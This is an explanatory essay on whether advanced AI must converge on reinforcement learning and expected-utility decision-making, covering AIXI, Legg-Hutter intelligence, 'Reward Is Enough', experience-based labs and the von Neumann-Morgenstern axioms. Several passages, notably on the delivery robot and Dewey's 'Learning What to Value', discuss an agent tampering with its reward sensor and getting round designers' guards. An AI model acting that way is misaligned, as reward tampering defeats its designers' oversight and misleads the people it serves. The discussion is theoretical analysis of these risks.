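# Whether advanced AI systems must converge on reinforcement learning and expected-utility decision-making

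## Reinforcement learning, expected utility and what convergence would mean

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring its actions and changing the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. According to expected-utility theory, an agent choosing under uncertainty should rate how good each possible outcome would be, weight each rating by the outcome's probability, and take the option with the highest total. Reinforcement learning developed in computer science, with many ideas from the study of animal learning, and expected-utility theory belongs mainly to economics and philosophy. Some theorists think that any sufficiently capable artificial intelligence (AI) agent will have been shaped by reinforcement learning, will choose as expected-utility theory prescribes, or both, whatever design its makers start from. Others reply that the theorems behind this view do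 not support so strong a conclusion, that quite different designs may be just as capable, or that the first general systems will be too unpredictable for anyone to infer their form from theory.

### Learning from reward

At each step, a reinforcement learning system receives an observation, picks an action, and gets a reward, which is a single number the training process assigns to what the system just did. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions based on what it has observed. A policy can be random, in which case it sets only the probability of each action. The system isn't told which action was correct, so it has to try actions, and training then changes the policy based on the rewards.

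Suppose a program sends a delivery robot down either the left or the right road each morning. The reward is 1 if the parcel arrives on time and 0 if it is late. The program keeps one number, s, for the lead of left over right. It starts at zero, and the program chooses left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which at the start is 50%. After a reward of 1, s moves towards the road just taken, by an amount equal to the probability that the policy had given to the other road. After a reward of 0, s moves away from the road just taken by that same amount. Four mornings might go like this:

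| Morning | Road taken | Reward | s afterwards | Chance of left next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 1 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 2 | right | 0 | 1.12 | 75% |
| 3 | left | 1 | 1.37 | 80% |
| 4 | left | 0 | 1.17 | 76% |

The late parcel on the fourth morning reduces the left road's lead only slightly. The program also keeps some chance of going right. This is useful because the right road may improve, and the program can only find out by trying it. A large neural network has billions of adjustable numbers instead of s, but the principle is the same.

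Most tasks run over many steps, and an action can pay off long after the system takes it. Researchers therefore usually have the system maximise the discounted return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a system can have a reward of 5 now or 10 two steps later. If γ is 0.9, the later reward is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, so the system should wait. If γ is 0.5, the later reward is worth only 0.5² × 10 = 2.5, so the system should take the 5.

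### Expected utility

Now take a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Half of 10 minus half of 4 is 3, so the bet gains £3 on average. Expected utility has the same shape, with utilities in place of pounds. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o, a number for how strongly the agent prefers it. If every pound is worth the same to the agent, utility can be measured in pounds, and the bet has an expected utility of 3, compared with 0 for declining.

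Few people are like that. Suppose instead that an agent's utility is the square root of its total wealth, so that each extra pound adds less than the one before. With £100, the agent has a utility of 10 if it declines the bet. If it accepts, it has an even chance of √110 or √96, which averages about 10.14, so it should accept. An agent with only £4 has a utility of 2 if it declines and an even chance of √14 or 0 if it accepts, which averages about 1.87, so it should decline the same bet. Daniel Bernoulli made the same point in 1738 about a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning 20,000 ducats. At a price of 9,000 ducats, he argued, the ticket could be a sensible purchase for someone rich but not for someone very poor.

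The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. In the encyclopedia's example, a walker decides whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Suppose being dry but encumbered has utility 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but the better choice is now to leave the umbrella, which has an expected utility of 4.4 compared with 4 for taking it. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which option is better, so the zero and the unit are as arbitrary as those of a temperature scale.

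Philosophers mostly treat expected utility theory as a norm for how people should choose. Economists have often used it to predict how people do choose, and in many real situations it predicts badly. People arguing about AI also use it to predict behavior, but they tend to justify the prediction by appealing to the norm, on the grounds that a capable enough agent would not make mistakes and so would choose as it should. The norm is open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality (roughly, of choosing good means to one's ends). But it lists four challenges to the idea that the theory covers all rational preferences: infinite or unbounded value, goods that have no common measure, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk.

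### Reward, value, utility and goal

The words "reward", "value", "utility" and "goal" can all sound like names for what an agent wants, so people can easily switch between them without noticing.

Reward is the number that the training process assigns, which in the delivery example is each morning's 1 or 0. Training uses it to change the policy, and the robot can go on delivering parcels for years after the scoring stops. A value estimate is a learned prediction of the return that will follow from a situation or an action. Averaging the four mornings gives an estimate of 0.67 for the left road and 0 for the right, though after so few tries either figure may be badly wrong. Reward and value can differ greatly. A chess program rewarded only for winning may give up its queen for no immediate reward because it estimates that the resulting position has a high value.

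A utility function represents an agent's preferences, and it need not exist anywhere inside the agent. The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, describes what goes wrong when researchers equate it with reward. A woman, Miriam, gets a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid the flu. An observer who infers rewards directly from choices will wrongly conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. If having the flu counts as −100 for her, and the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%, then the vaccination is worth 15 to her even though it carries no reward of its own. A utility function can represent that she prefers to be vaccinated, and how strongly, but it leaves out her reason, without which it is hard to say what she would do if next year's vaccine did not work.

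The word "goal" is the loosest of the four. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest that the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour is that the goal combines with new knowledge to guide what the agent does. Psychologists test for this by training a rat to find water in a maze and then moving the water. If the rat needs very little retraining to stop running to the old spot, they take that as evidence that it has a goal rather than only a habit.

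Abel and Ho review results showing that some goals cannot be expressed as a reward, at least not the standard kind, which depends only on the latest step. For example, a robot alternates between two rooms and shows a green or a red light in each. Its designer wants the same colour in both rooms and does not mind which. Let a and b be the rewards for green and red in the first room, and c and d the rewards for green and red in the second. The two acceptable policies earn a + c and b + d, and the two unacceptable ones earn a + d and b + c. Both pairs add up to a + b + c + d, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the designer picks. Discounting does not help, because it only rescales c and d. A reward that also depended on the colour in the previous room would fix the problem.

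In 2023, Bowling and colleagues proved exactly which preferences standard rewards can represent. On Abel and Ho's account, such rewards can represent an agent's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy the four axioms that underlie expected-utility theory and a fifth condition about timing. Standard rewards can therefore express only expected-utility preferences, and not all of those. Theorists have also begun to treat reward maximisation and expected utility separately for ideal agents. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable model of a perfect reward maximiser, to utility functions more generally.

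### Four claims

Once these terms are apart, the idea that advanced AI will converge turns out to contain at least four claims:

- The training claim: developers will produce advanced agents mainly by reinforcement learning.
- The behaviour claim: advanced agents will act as if maximising expected utility.
- The mechanism claim: advanced agents will contain an explicit utility function and compute with it.
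- The motive claim: agents trained on reward will pursue reward itself.

None of these claims follows from the others. Engineers could hand-code a route planner with a map, a table of likely delays and a utility for each arrival time, and have it calculate each route's expected utility and choose the highest. This planner would fit the behaviour and mechanism claims without having been trained by reinforcement learning.

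Conversely, reinforcement learning can produce choices that no ranking fits. Suppose a system sees two of three options, X, Y and Z, picks one, and receives a reward of 1 if most of three raters prefer its pick. The first rater ranks them X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X and the third Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The policy that earns full reward therefore picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, and no assignment of utilities to the three options fits these choices. A utility function can fit them if the pair on offer counts as part of the outcome, but it is then much less clear what the utility description rules out.

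A system can also make the same choices as an expected-utility maximiser without computing utilities. With the first set of numbers in the umbrella example, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility whenever the chance of rain is above one half. A device with the single rule "take it if rain is more likely than not" would therefore make exactly the choices of an expected-utility maximiser. Conversely, a planner with a sound utility function may choose inconsistently because it has too little time to search.

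The delivery robot example also bears on the motive claim. If a sensor at the customer's door generates the reward, one trained system might aim for prompt delivery and another for a high sensor reading. While the sensor works and the robot cannot reach its wiring, the two systems behave alike and earn the same rewards. They behave differently once tampering becomes possible. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, cautions that an agent trained by reinforcement learning often does not adopt the reward as its utility function, especially when it operates in conditions unlike those of its training.

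Which of the claims is true matters a great deal to people who try to predict or shape what AI systems do. If the training claim holds, designing rewards is one of the main ways they can influence a system. If the behaviour claim holds, they can make forecasts from an agent's preferences alone, just as one can expect a strong chess player to win without foreseeing the moves. If the mechanism claim holds as well, there is something inside the system to find, read and perhaps correct. If the motive claim holds, better rewards may not be enough, because the agent would have a reason to take control of the scoring. Levine illustrates the underlying worry with a drone, which can deliver a pizza or a bomb depending on its goal. He thinks a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance.

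### How strong a claim, and about which systems

People also make these claims in much stronger or weaker forms. "Any sufficiently capable agent must act as an expected-utility maximiser" is a claim of necessity, so a single possible counterexample refutes it, even one that nobody would ever build. "Advanced agents will probably act this way" is a forecast. A strange but possible design barely weakens it, while facts about cost, commercial competition and engineers' habits become relevant. "Advanced agents will be pushed towards acting this way" is weaker still, since an agent can be pushed in that direction without getting very far. Levine makes this third kind of claim. An agent with circular preferences would pay to trade its way round the circle and end up poorer, so competition may, over time, select for agents that are well modelled as maximising something. A proof that circular preferences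 are costly does not settle how far such selection would go, which is an empirical question.

It also matters which systems a claim is about. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe machine intelligence as a continuum from systems of roughly human ability, through systems more capable than large organisations of people, to a theoretical endpoint they call Universal AI. They regard the endpoint as well understood in theory. They are more guarded about human-level systems, writing that the likely architecture is more concrete than it has ever been, but not certain.

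A result about systems at the limit of capability may not apply to early designs, the first systems of broadly human-level ability, because those have to decide in limited time on limited hardware. Levine considers the assumption of unlimited computation a serious drawback of the classical picture, since updating beliefs exactly takes a great deal of computation and the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps. Similarly, inconsistent choices by the systems of 2026 would be good evidence about early designs but much weaker evidence about systems at the limit. Someone can therefore expect systems at the limit to maximise expected utility and still expect that the first general systems will not.

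## The view that general agents will be reward maximisers

The theoretical case for this view rests on AIXI, the perfect reward maximiser that Marcus Hutter first described in 2000. AIXI is a rule for choosing actions, given unlimited computing power and almost no prior knowledge. The agent assumes only that some computer program could generate its world, and it aims to collect as much reward as it can before a fixed last step.

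### How AIXI chooses an action

At step t, AIXI takes the action

aₜ = argmax_aₜ Σ_oₜrₜ … max_aₘ Σ_oₘrₘ (rₜ + … + rₘ) × Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, and m is the last step. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Each q is a computer program that models a possible world by printing the observations and rewards that would follow from the agent's actions. The final sum runs over every program whose output matches the agent's history so far and then continues with the future under consideration. A program that is ℓ(q) bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit halves the weight and simpler worlds count for more. The bracket adds up the rewards from now until the last step. The alternating max and Σ represent planning. At every future step, the agent picks its best action (max), and the formula averages over the ways the world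 could respond (Σ).

With only two candidate worlds, one can do the sum by hand. Suppose the agent faces two buttons. In the plain world, which takes a 2-bit program, the left button pays 0.5 at every press and the right button pays nothing. In the generous world, which takes a 4-bit program, the left button also pays 0.5 but the right one pays 1. The weights are 1/4 and 1/16, so the agent starts out 80% confident that it is in the plain world. If it has ten presses, its two sensible plans compare as follows:

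| Plan | Total in the plain world (80%) | Total in the generous world (20%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press left every time | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Press right once, then keep to the better button | 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |

AIXI therefore presses right, even though it calculates that the press will probably yield no reward. If there is no reward, the generous world's program no longer matches the history and drops out of the sum, and the agent goes back to the left button. With only three presses, the expected totals would be 1.5 for staying with the left button and 1.4 for trying the right, so AIXI would never try the right button. As Genewein and colleagues point out, AIXI needs no separate bonus for curiosity. It explores only when it expects the information to increase its total reward.

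### Intelligence as expected reward

Shane Legg and Hutter turned this picture into a definition of intelligence in 2007. Roughly, an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can achieve goals in many different environments, and they express the goals as rewards. The score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, and V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward there. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward so that the sum stays finite. In the two-button example, always pressing left scores 5/4 + 5/16, or about 1.56. Pressing right once and then staying with the better button scores 4.5/4 + 10/16, or 1.75, so the second policy is more intelligent by this measure. AIXI chooses its actions by much the same weighted sum, so no other agent can score higher.

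Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use this score to make sense of the continuum from human-level AI to Universal AI. They identify Universal AI with AIXI and treat it as a limit that real systems can approach from below. They don't propose the score as a way to measure products. They note that AIXI's optimality doesn't mean it earns the most reward in every environment, and that a specialised algorithm may beat it on any particular set of benchmarks. But as the set of tasks gets broader, AIXI must eventually overtake the specialist, provided both have learned from the same data. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect convergence, since it suggests that increasing generality leaves less room for agents that do something other than maximise expected reward.

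They also connect the theory to present-day systems. Most of AIXI's work could in principle go into prediction, and pretraining a large model on internet text looks like a limited approximation of AIXI's ideal predictor. AIXI adds explicit planning to this. They write that it is an open question whether reinforcement learning and the software around today's agents supply that planning, and they call the whole argument neither complete nor conclusive. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build an engine.

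### What the theory leaves open

Nobody can run AIXI, because it sums over all programs, including ones that never finish, and no procedure can reliably tell which those are. Joel Veness, Hutter, David Silver and colleagues built an approximation that learned some simple games, including a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze. But brute-force approximations need enormous increases in computing power for modest gains. A practical system has to take shortcuts, and engineers can't learn from the optimality result which shortcuts to take or whether a system that takes them will still look much like AIXI.

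The choice of starting weights is a more serious problem. The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, much as the length of a sentence depends on the language. For pure prediction this matters little in the long run, because data correct a bad starting guess. But an agent gets no data about things it never tries. Suppose that on a different machine a 1-bit program generates a third candidate, a trap world. In this world the left button gives a reward of 0.5 as usual, but once the agent presses the right button, neither button ever gives a reward again. The trap world now has weight 1/2. Pressing left every time still gives a total of 5, while trying the right button has an expected total of about 2.2. AIXI will therefore always press left, however long it lives. Since the left button gives 0.5 in all three worlds, pressing it will never show AIXI that the trap isn't real.

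Jan Leike and Hutter proved a general result of this kind in 2015, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. For any computable policy, some choice of machine will make AIXI follow that policy as long as its expected future reward is more than tiny. They concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective, because an AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum on another. This weakens the convergence argument considerably, because we can predict very little about what an ideal reward maximiser will do until someone has fixed the prior. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the practical remedy may be to train on as much interesting real-world data as possible, which would amount to getting the prior from the world.

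AIXI also can't represent itself, or another AIXI, as part of the world, because it considers only computable worlds and AIXI is uncomputable. It can't consider that a falling beam might crush its processor, or that another AIXI might be bargaining with it. A real agent runs on hardware that can break or that somebody can alter, and much of the worry about advanced AI is about how an agent would respond to that. According to Genewein and colleagues, Meulemans and others extended the theory in 2025 to agents that are part of their environment and can reason about agents like themselves.

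Defining intelligence by reward partly assumes the conclusion. Genewein and colleagues say that AIXI is the upper bound "by definition". If the convergence view is only that the most intelligent agents maximise reward, it follows from the definition. The substantive claim is that the definition is a good one. Legg and Hutter argue that it includes many informal ideas of intelligence as special cases. It is also more flexible than the standard rewards of the previous section. AIXI's reward can depend on the entire history, so it could express the goal of showing the same colour of light in two rooms. But the definition still requires every goal to be reduced to a single number, and someone who thinks that some goods have no common measure will not accept that.

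A high score on this measure doesn't show what kind of agent earned it, just as a device with one rule could match a maximiser's choices about the umbrella. Alexander makes a similar point about people in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*. People could sit at screens that display observations and rewards, and be ranked against each other in a tournament. This would show that people can act as reinforcement learning agents, just as a chess tournament shows that they can play chess, but it wouldn't show that they maximise a reward in the rest of their lives.

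### Reward is enough

Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton made a more practical case in *Reward Is Enough* (2021). Silver had led the work on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. The four researchers conjecture that a sufficiently good learner, maximising a simple reward in a world as rich as ours, would pick up perception, language, social intelligence and other abilities because each helps it get more reward. One of their examples is a squirrel rewarded only for avoiding hunger. To do that well, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to bury them, remember where they are and mislead other squirrels that might steal them.

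Silver and colleagues argue that if an agent can keep adjusting its behaviour to increase its reward, it must eventually develop any ability that its environment keeps requiring. That condition may not hold, because a learner can settle into a passable habit and never come across a better one, as the button-pressing agent does when it expects a trap. They acknowledge that they can't guarantee how much experience a learner would need, and that one could construct environments in which it would fail, so their claim is a conjecture about what will happen in practice.

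Alexander objects that nobody can establish such a conjecture by checking abilities one at a time. People can design reinforcement learning agents, so a general intelligence should be able to as well, and reward would have to be enough for that ability too. If a reinforcement learning agent can learn chess, another should be able to design an agent that learns chess, a third should be able to design that designer, and so on without end.

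Alexander then sketches an environment that might end the regress. An agent must write a new agent in exactly k keystrokes, with k changing each time, and prove that the code is an agent. It then receives a reward equal to the new agent's measured quality. The keystroke rule prevents it from collecting quick rewards by writing trivial agents. The proof is needed because no general procedure can tell whether a piece of code will get stuck in an endless loop. The scheme still lacks a measure of quality. Alexander complains that Silver and colleagues never say what would make an agent "sufficiently powerful", and the best-known candidate, Legg and Hutter's score, is uncomputable. Computable approximations exist, but he doubts that training on them would produce dramatic success.

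This shows that the conjecture is unproven, as its authors would presumably accept, but gives little reason to think it false. Alexander also suggested that sceptics might retreat to the claim that computers will never master the design of reinforcement learning agents. That claim looks harder to defend now, since Genewein and colleagues say that AI has just begun to automate AI research. However, these systems first learned from huge amounts of human writing, so they don't show that reward alone would have been enough.

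Some defenders of the conjecture point to evolution, which produced human intelligence and looks like a kind of trial-and-error learning. Alexander replies that natural selection doesn't give organisms a reward, and that it is hard to say what the reward would be. Whether an animal with 20 weak offspring is doing better than one with three strong offspring may depend on a heat wave generations later. Fitness depends on descendants who don't exist yet, and a learner can't wait that long for a reward.

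### The ceiling on human data

By 2025, the practical case for reinforcement learning had to address language models, which had become far more general than any game-playing program, mostly by imitating human text. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argued that imitation can make a system competent at many things but probably can't make it superhuman at most of those that matter. One main reason was that developers had used, or would soon use, most of the high-quality human data that could still improve a strong system. The other was that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs are by their nature not in the existing data. Agents that learn from their own interactions don't run out of data in the same way, because they generate better data as they improve.

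Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by mathematicians over many years, then generated about 100 million more by reinforcement learning, with software checking its work. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton see a second limit in how developers score language models. If an expert rates an answer before anyone has tried it, the system can't learn a strategy whose value the expert doesn't recognise. They want "grounded" rewards instead, which come from consequences. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can judge the recipe better than someone who has only read it. An agent could combine many such signals according to what its user wants. If a user asks to get fitter, the reward might draw on heart rate,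 sleep and steps taken, and the agent could adjust the mixture over time based on how satisfied the user is.

AI's achievements since then count against part of this argument, because systems that started from human text have found things that no human knew. Genewein and colleagues list results that AI systems produced in 2026, including a proof that solutions of the forced Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups. These systems did not rely on imitation alone, so the results are compatible with Silver and Sutton's narrower claim that imitation needs a supplement. AlphaProof itself began with human proofs. How much reinforcement learning contributed to what today's general systems can do is a separate and difficult question.

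"Reward" now has a broad meaning. Silver and Sutton allow a learned network to derive the reward from conversations with the user, and they count feedback from people as part of experience. This makes the proposal more plausible as engineering, but it also makes convergence on reward easier to achieve, since a system that learns mainly from what people tell it could qualify.

### Two companies betting on experience

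Both men have since founded companies. Silver left Google DeepMind and started Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that investors put in $1.1 billion in April 2026, at a valuation of $5 billion, in Europe's largest seed round so far. Three of the people who later joined Silver had worked with him on AlphaStar, a program that could beat the best human players of the video game StarCraft II.

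The plan relies more exclusively on experience than anything in the 2025 essay. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, describes a "superlearner" that would discover all its knowledge through its own experience, without pretraining or imitation, in a world built for it to learn in. Silver told WIRED, in *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, that human data is like a fossil fuel that has provided a shortcut. He expects the attempt to reach superintelligence through language models to fail.

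Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab in Toronto. Sutton considers present deep learning methods "weak and inefficient", according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and Javed explain their plans, starting from what they call the big world hypothesis. It holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. Every agent must therefore rely on rough approximations and keep revising them for the part of the world it is in. Today's language models mostly don't do this, because their weights stay fixed once people start using them.

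One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on a new example damages what it learned earlier. Sutton calls the problem "totally curable". He would give every weight its own learning rate and have the system learn those rates too, so that most weights barely change when a new example arrives. He would also keep adding random units to the network, so that it always has new ones to learn with.

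The lab is named after a design that Sutton outlined in a 2025 NeurIPS talk, *The Oak Architecture*. The design combines continual learning with planning. The agent builds a feature from its experience, sets itself the task of bringing that feature about, learns how to do so, learns a model of what happens when it does, and plans with that model. A household robot might pick out "the door is open" as a feature, learn to open doors, learn that this takes ten seconds and leads to the next room, and then plan in terms of doors instead of motor currents. Sutton said in the interview that nobody in the field had yet learned a model and then planned with it. Javed narrowed this claim to models built on abstractions that the agent discovers for itself. The qualification was necessary because DeepMind's MuZero had learned models of Go, chess and Atari games, and planned with them, in 2019.

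The two companies disagree on some points. A world built to teach an agent is a simulation or something close to it, and Sutton thinks any simulation that people write is microscopic compared with the real world. He calls synthetic data "a big mistake". But he does not object in principle to prior knowledge, and Javed is happy for developers to pretrain a model as much as they like if it keeps learning afterwards. The big world hypothesis is also hard to reconcile with AIXI, which weighs every computable world at once, because Sutton thinks no agent can behave close to optimally in even one. If he is right, reward may still drive an agent's learning, but theorems about perfect reward maximisers will be a poor guide to how the agent behaves.

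A billion-dollar seed round shows that some investors believe in the approach, but it is weak evidence that the approach will work. It is even weaker evidence of convergence, because both founders present their plans as a break with what the leading AI companies are doing.

### From games to the world

Richard Loosemore, a long-standing critic of this way of thinking about AI, argues that reinforcement learning's success at games doesn't justify extrapolating to the general control of behaviour in the world. Games suit reinforcement learning unusually well because the rules are fixed, the score is unambiguous, and a program can easily play millions of rounds. Without these conditions, trial and error becomes very slow. If a reward depends on getting 20 yes-or-no choices all right, random attempts will succeed about once in a million. Alexander gives the comic example of an agent that knows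 nothing and has to answer sums by typing. It types gibberish for millions of turns before it happens to answer 2 + 1 correctly.

Silver and Sutton accept much of this as history. They write that game-playing agents never made the leap from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones, and that human data gave AI its generality. But they argue that agents which can use computers now have access to abundant real-world signals. That deals with the shortage of rewards but does less for the shortage of attempts, because a drug trial takes months however clever the agent is, and they themselves suggest that this may slow AI's self-improvement. Pretraining helps by making the first attempts sensible. Loosemore's point therefore seems to be a stronger objection to Ineffable's plan to do without human data than to systems that begin with it, though it doesn't show that the plan will fail.

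Other critics come from within the field. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), David Abel, Mark Ho and Anna Harutyunyan argue that researchers should stop modelling environments in detail while leaving the agent vague. They also want researchers to treat learning as continual adaptation rather than a search that ends once a task is solved, a view Sutton and Javed share. The third dogma is the reward hypothesis, the idea that maximising a reward signal can capture every goal and purpose. Abel and colleagues would keep it but state its conditions explicitly, since it holds only for preferences that satisfy the axioms described in the previous section. An agent might have good reasons to violate some of those axioms, and then maximising reward would be the wrong description of what it is trying to do.

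### Utility instead of reward

In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey accepted that an ideal agent would maximise something, but he thought reward was the wrong thing to maximise. AIXI receives its reward as part of its input, so it prefers whichever future brings the most reward, however that reward is produced. Suppose the delivery robot of the previous section can either deliver parcels, for a reward of about 0.9 a day, or tamper with the sensor at the customer's door so that it reports a prompt delivery every day, for a reward of 1. If AIXI controlled the robot and was sure of these figures, it would tamper. Its designers could try to guard the sensor or punish tampering, but a more capable agent would be better at finding ways round these measures.

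Dewey proposed replacing the sum of rewards in AIXI's rule with a utility function that the designers supply. This function scores the agent's whole history of actions and observations. A history in which the robot rewired the sensor can get a low score, even if the sensor reads 1 from then on. The agent uses its current utility function to evaluate tampering with the sensor, so it rejects the plan.

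Designers will rarely know how to write such a function, so Dewey also described agents that learn what to value. These start with many possible utility functions and revise the probability of each as evidence comes in. Suppose the robot assigns a 70% probability to the customer caring only about speed and 30% to the customer caring only about getting the parcel intact. The fast road has utility 1 if the customer cares about speed and 0 otherwise. The smooth road has utility 0.8 if the customer cares about speed and 1 otherwise. The fast road then has an expected utility of 0.7 and the smooth one 0.86, so the robot should take the smooth road, though asking the customer might be better still.

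Under the proposal, designers still have the hard task of specifying what counts as evidence about the right utility function. If they get that wrong, an agent may learn the wrong values with great confidence. Dewey also had no way to train such a system, whereas reinforcement learning has long produced systems that work. His criticism applies most directly to agents like AIXI, which are defined as pursuing the reward signal. Whether it applies to a trained neural network depends on the motive claim, because training on a reward need not produce a system that pursues it.

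Still, the argument separates the view that advanced agents will maximise expected utility from the view that they will maximise reward, which people often treat as the same. AIXI and Dewey's agents both choose the action with the best probability-weighted average outcome, but they would do opposite things at the customer's door. Someone can therefore expect advanced agents to maximise expected utility, yet think it a mistake to build them as reward maximisers and doubt that capable designers will keep doing so.

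## The view that capable agents will act as expected-utility maximisers

The main argument for expecting capable agents to maximise expected utility is a coherence argument, which does not depend on reward or on any method of training. An agent whose choices are inconsistent will sometimes give up things it values and get nothing in return. A capable agent, or the people who build it, will presumably notice this waste and correct it. Once all such waste is gone, the agent must be choosing as if it maximised expected utility. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, applied an argument of this kind to AI in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on the risks of AI, later developed it. Both rely on a result from economics.

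### Four axioms and a theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what an agent's preferences must be like for expected utility to describe them. They considered preferences between lotteries. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C yields A with probability p and C otherwise, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery too. A ≽ B means that the agent finds A at least as good as B, and A ≻ B means that it strictly prefers A. If both A ≽ B and B ≽ A hold, the agent is indifferent between the two. The theorem has four axioms, in which p and q are always greater than 0 and less than 1:

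| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≽ B or B ≽ A | Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. |
| Continuity | If A ≻ B ≻ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C for some p and q | The agent will risk C to get A instead of B if the risk is small enough, but not if it is large enough. |
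| Independence | If A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C for every C and p | Mixing the same chance of the same third thing into both options doesn't change which is better. |

Continuity is probably the least familiar of these. A person violates it if they would refuse any risk of death, however small, in exchange for a better dinner. Most people accept such a risk whenever they drive to a restaurant.

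Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This representation theorem describes the pattern of an agent's preferences, but not what the agent wants or how it makes its choices.

### Building a utility function

Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to a carrot. We can set the utility of the best outcome, the apple, to 1 and that of the worst, the carrot, to 0. To find the utility of the banana, we let the agent choose between a banana for certain and a lottery that yields an apple with probability p and a carrot otherwise. If the agent takes the lottery when p is 0.9 but keeps the banana when p is 0.4, continuity and the other axioms guarantee that it is indifferent at some p in between. If that p is 0.7,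 the banana has a utility of 0.7.

This number also determines how the agent must choose in cases it has never faced. Suppose it must choose between an even chance of a banana or a carrot and a 40% chance of an apple, with a carrot otherwise. The agent finds a banana exactly as good as a 70% chance of an apple, with a carrot otherwise, so by independence we can replace the banana with that gamble without making the first lottery better or worse. The first lottery then gives a 35% chance of an apple, with a carrot otherwise, so the agent must prefer the second. The expected utilities of the two lotteries are these same chances of an apple, 0.35 and 0.4. In general, the utility of an outcome is the chance of the best outcome that the agent finds exactly as good, and the expected utility of a lottery is its total chance of the best outcome after all such swaps. Most of the proof shows that the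 axioms permit these swaps.

### A loss of three pence a round

Economists who accept the axioms usually regard them as requirements of rationality, but someone predicting how an AI will behave needs a reason to think it will satisfy them. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) admitted that it is hard to argue that a system that evolved in some complicated way must obey a particular list of axioms. He thought it much stronger to argue that breaking them harms the agent. He therefore restated the theory in terms of "vulnerabilities", which use up an agent's resources with no benefit by the agent's own standards.

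The simplest vulnerability is a circular preference, which violates transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, and would pay a penny for each of these swaps. It starts with an apple and £5, and meets a trader who has all three.

| Trade | The agent gives | The agent gets | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | apple and 1p | banana | £4.99 |
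| 2 | banana and 1p | carrot | £4.98 |
| 3 | carrot and 1p | apple | £4.97 |

The agent wanted to make all three trades, but it now has the apple it started with and 3p less. After 166 rounds it has 2p left, which it spends on two more trades. It ends up with a carrot and no money to trade for the apple it would prefer. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. No utilities fit these preferences, because the banana's would have to be higher than the apple's, the carrot's higher than the banana's, and the apple's higher than the carrot's.

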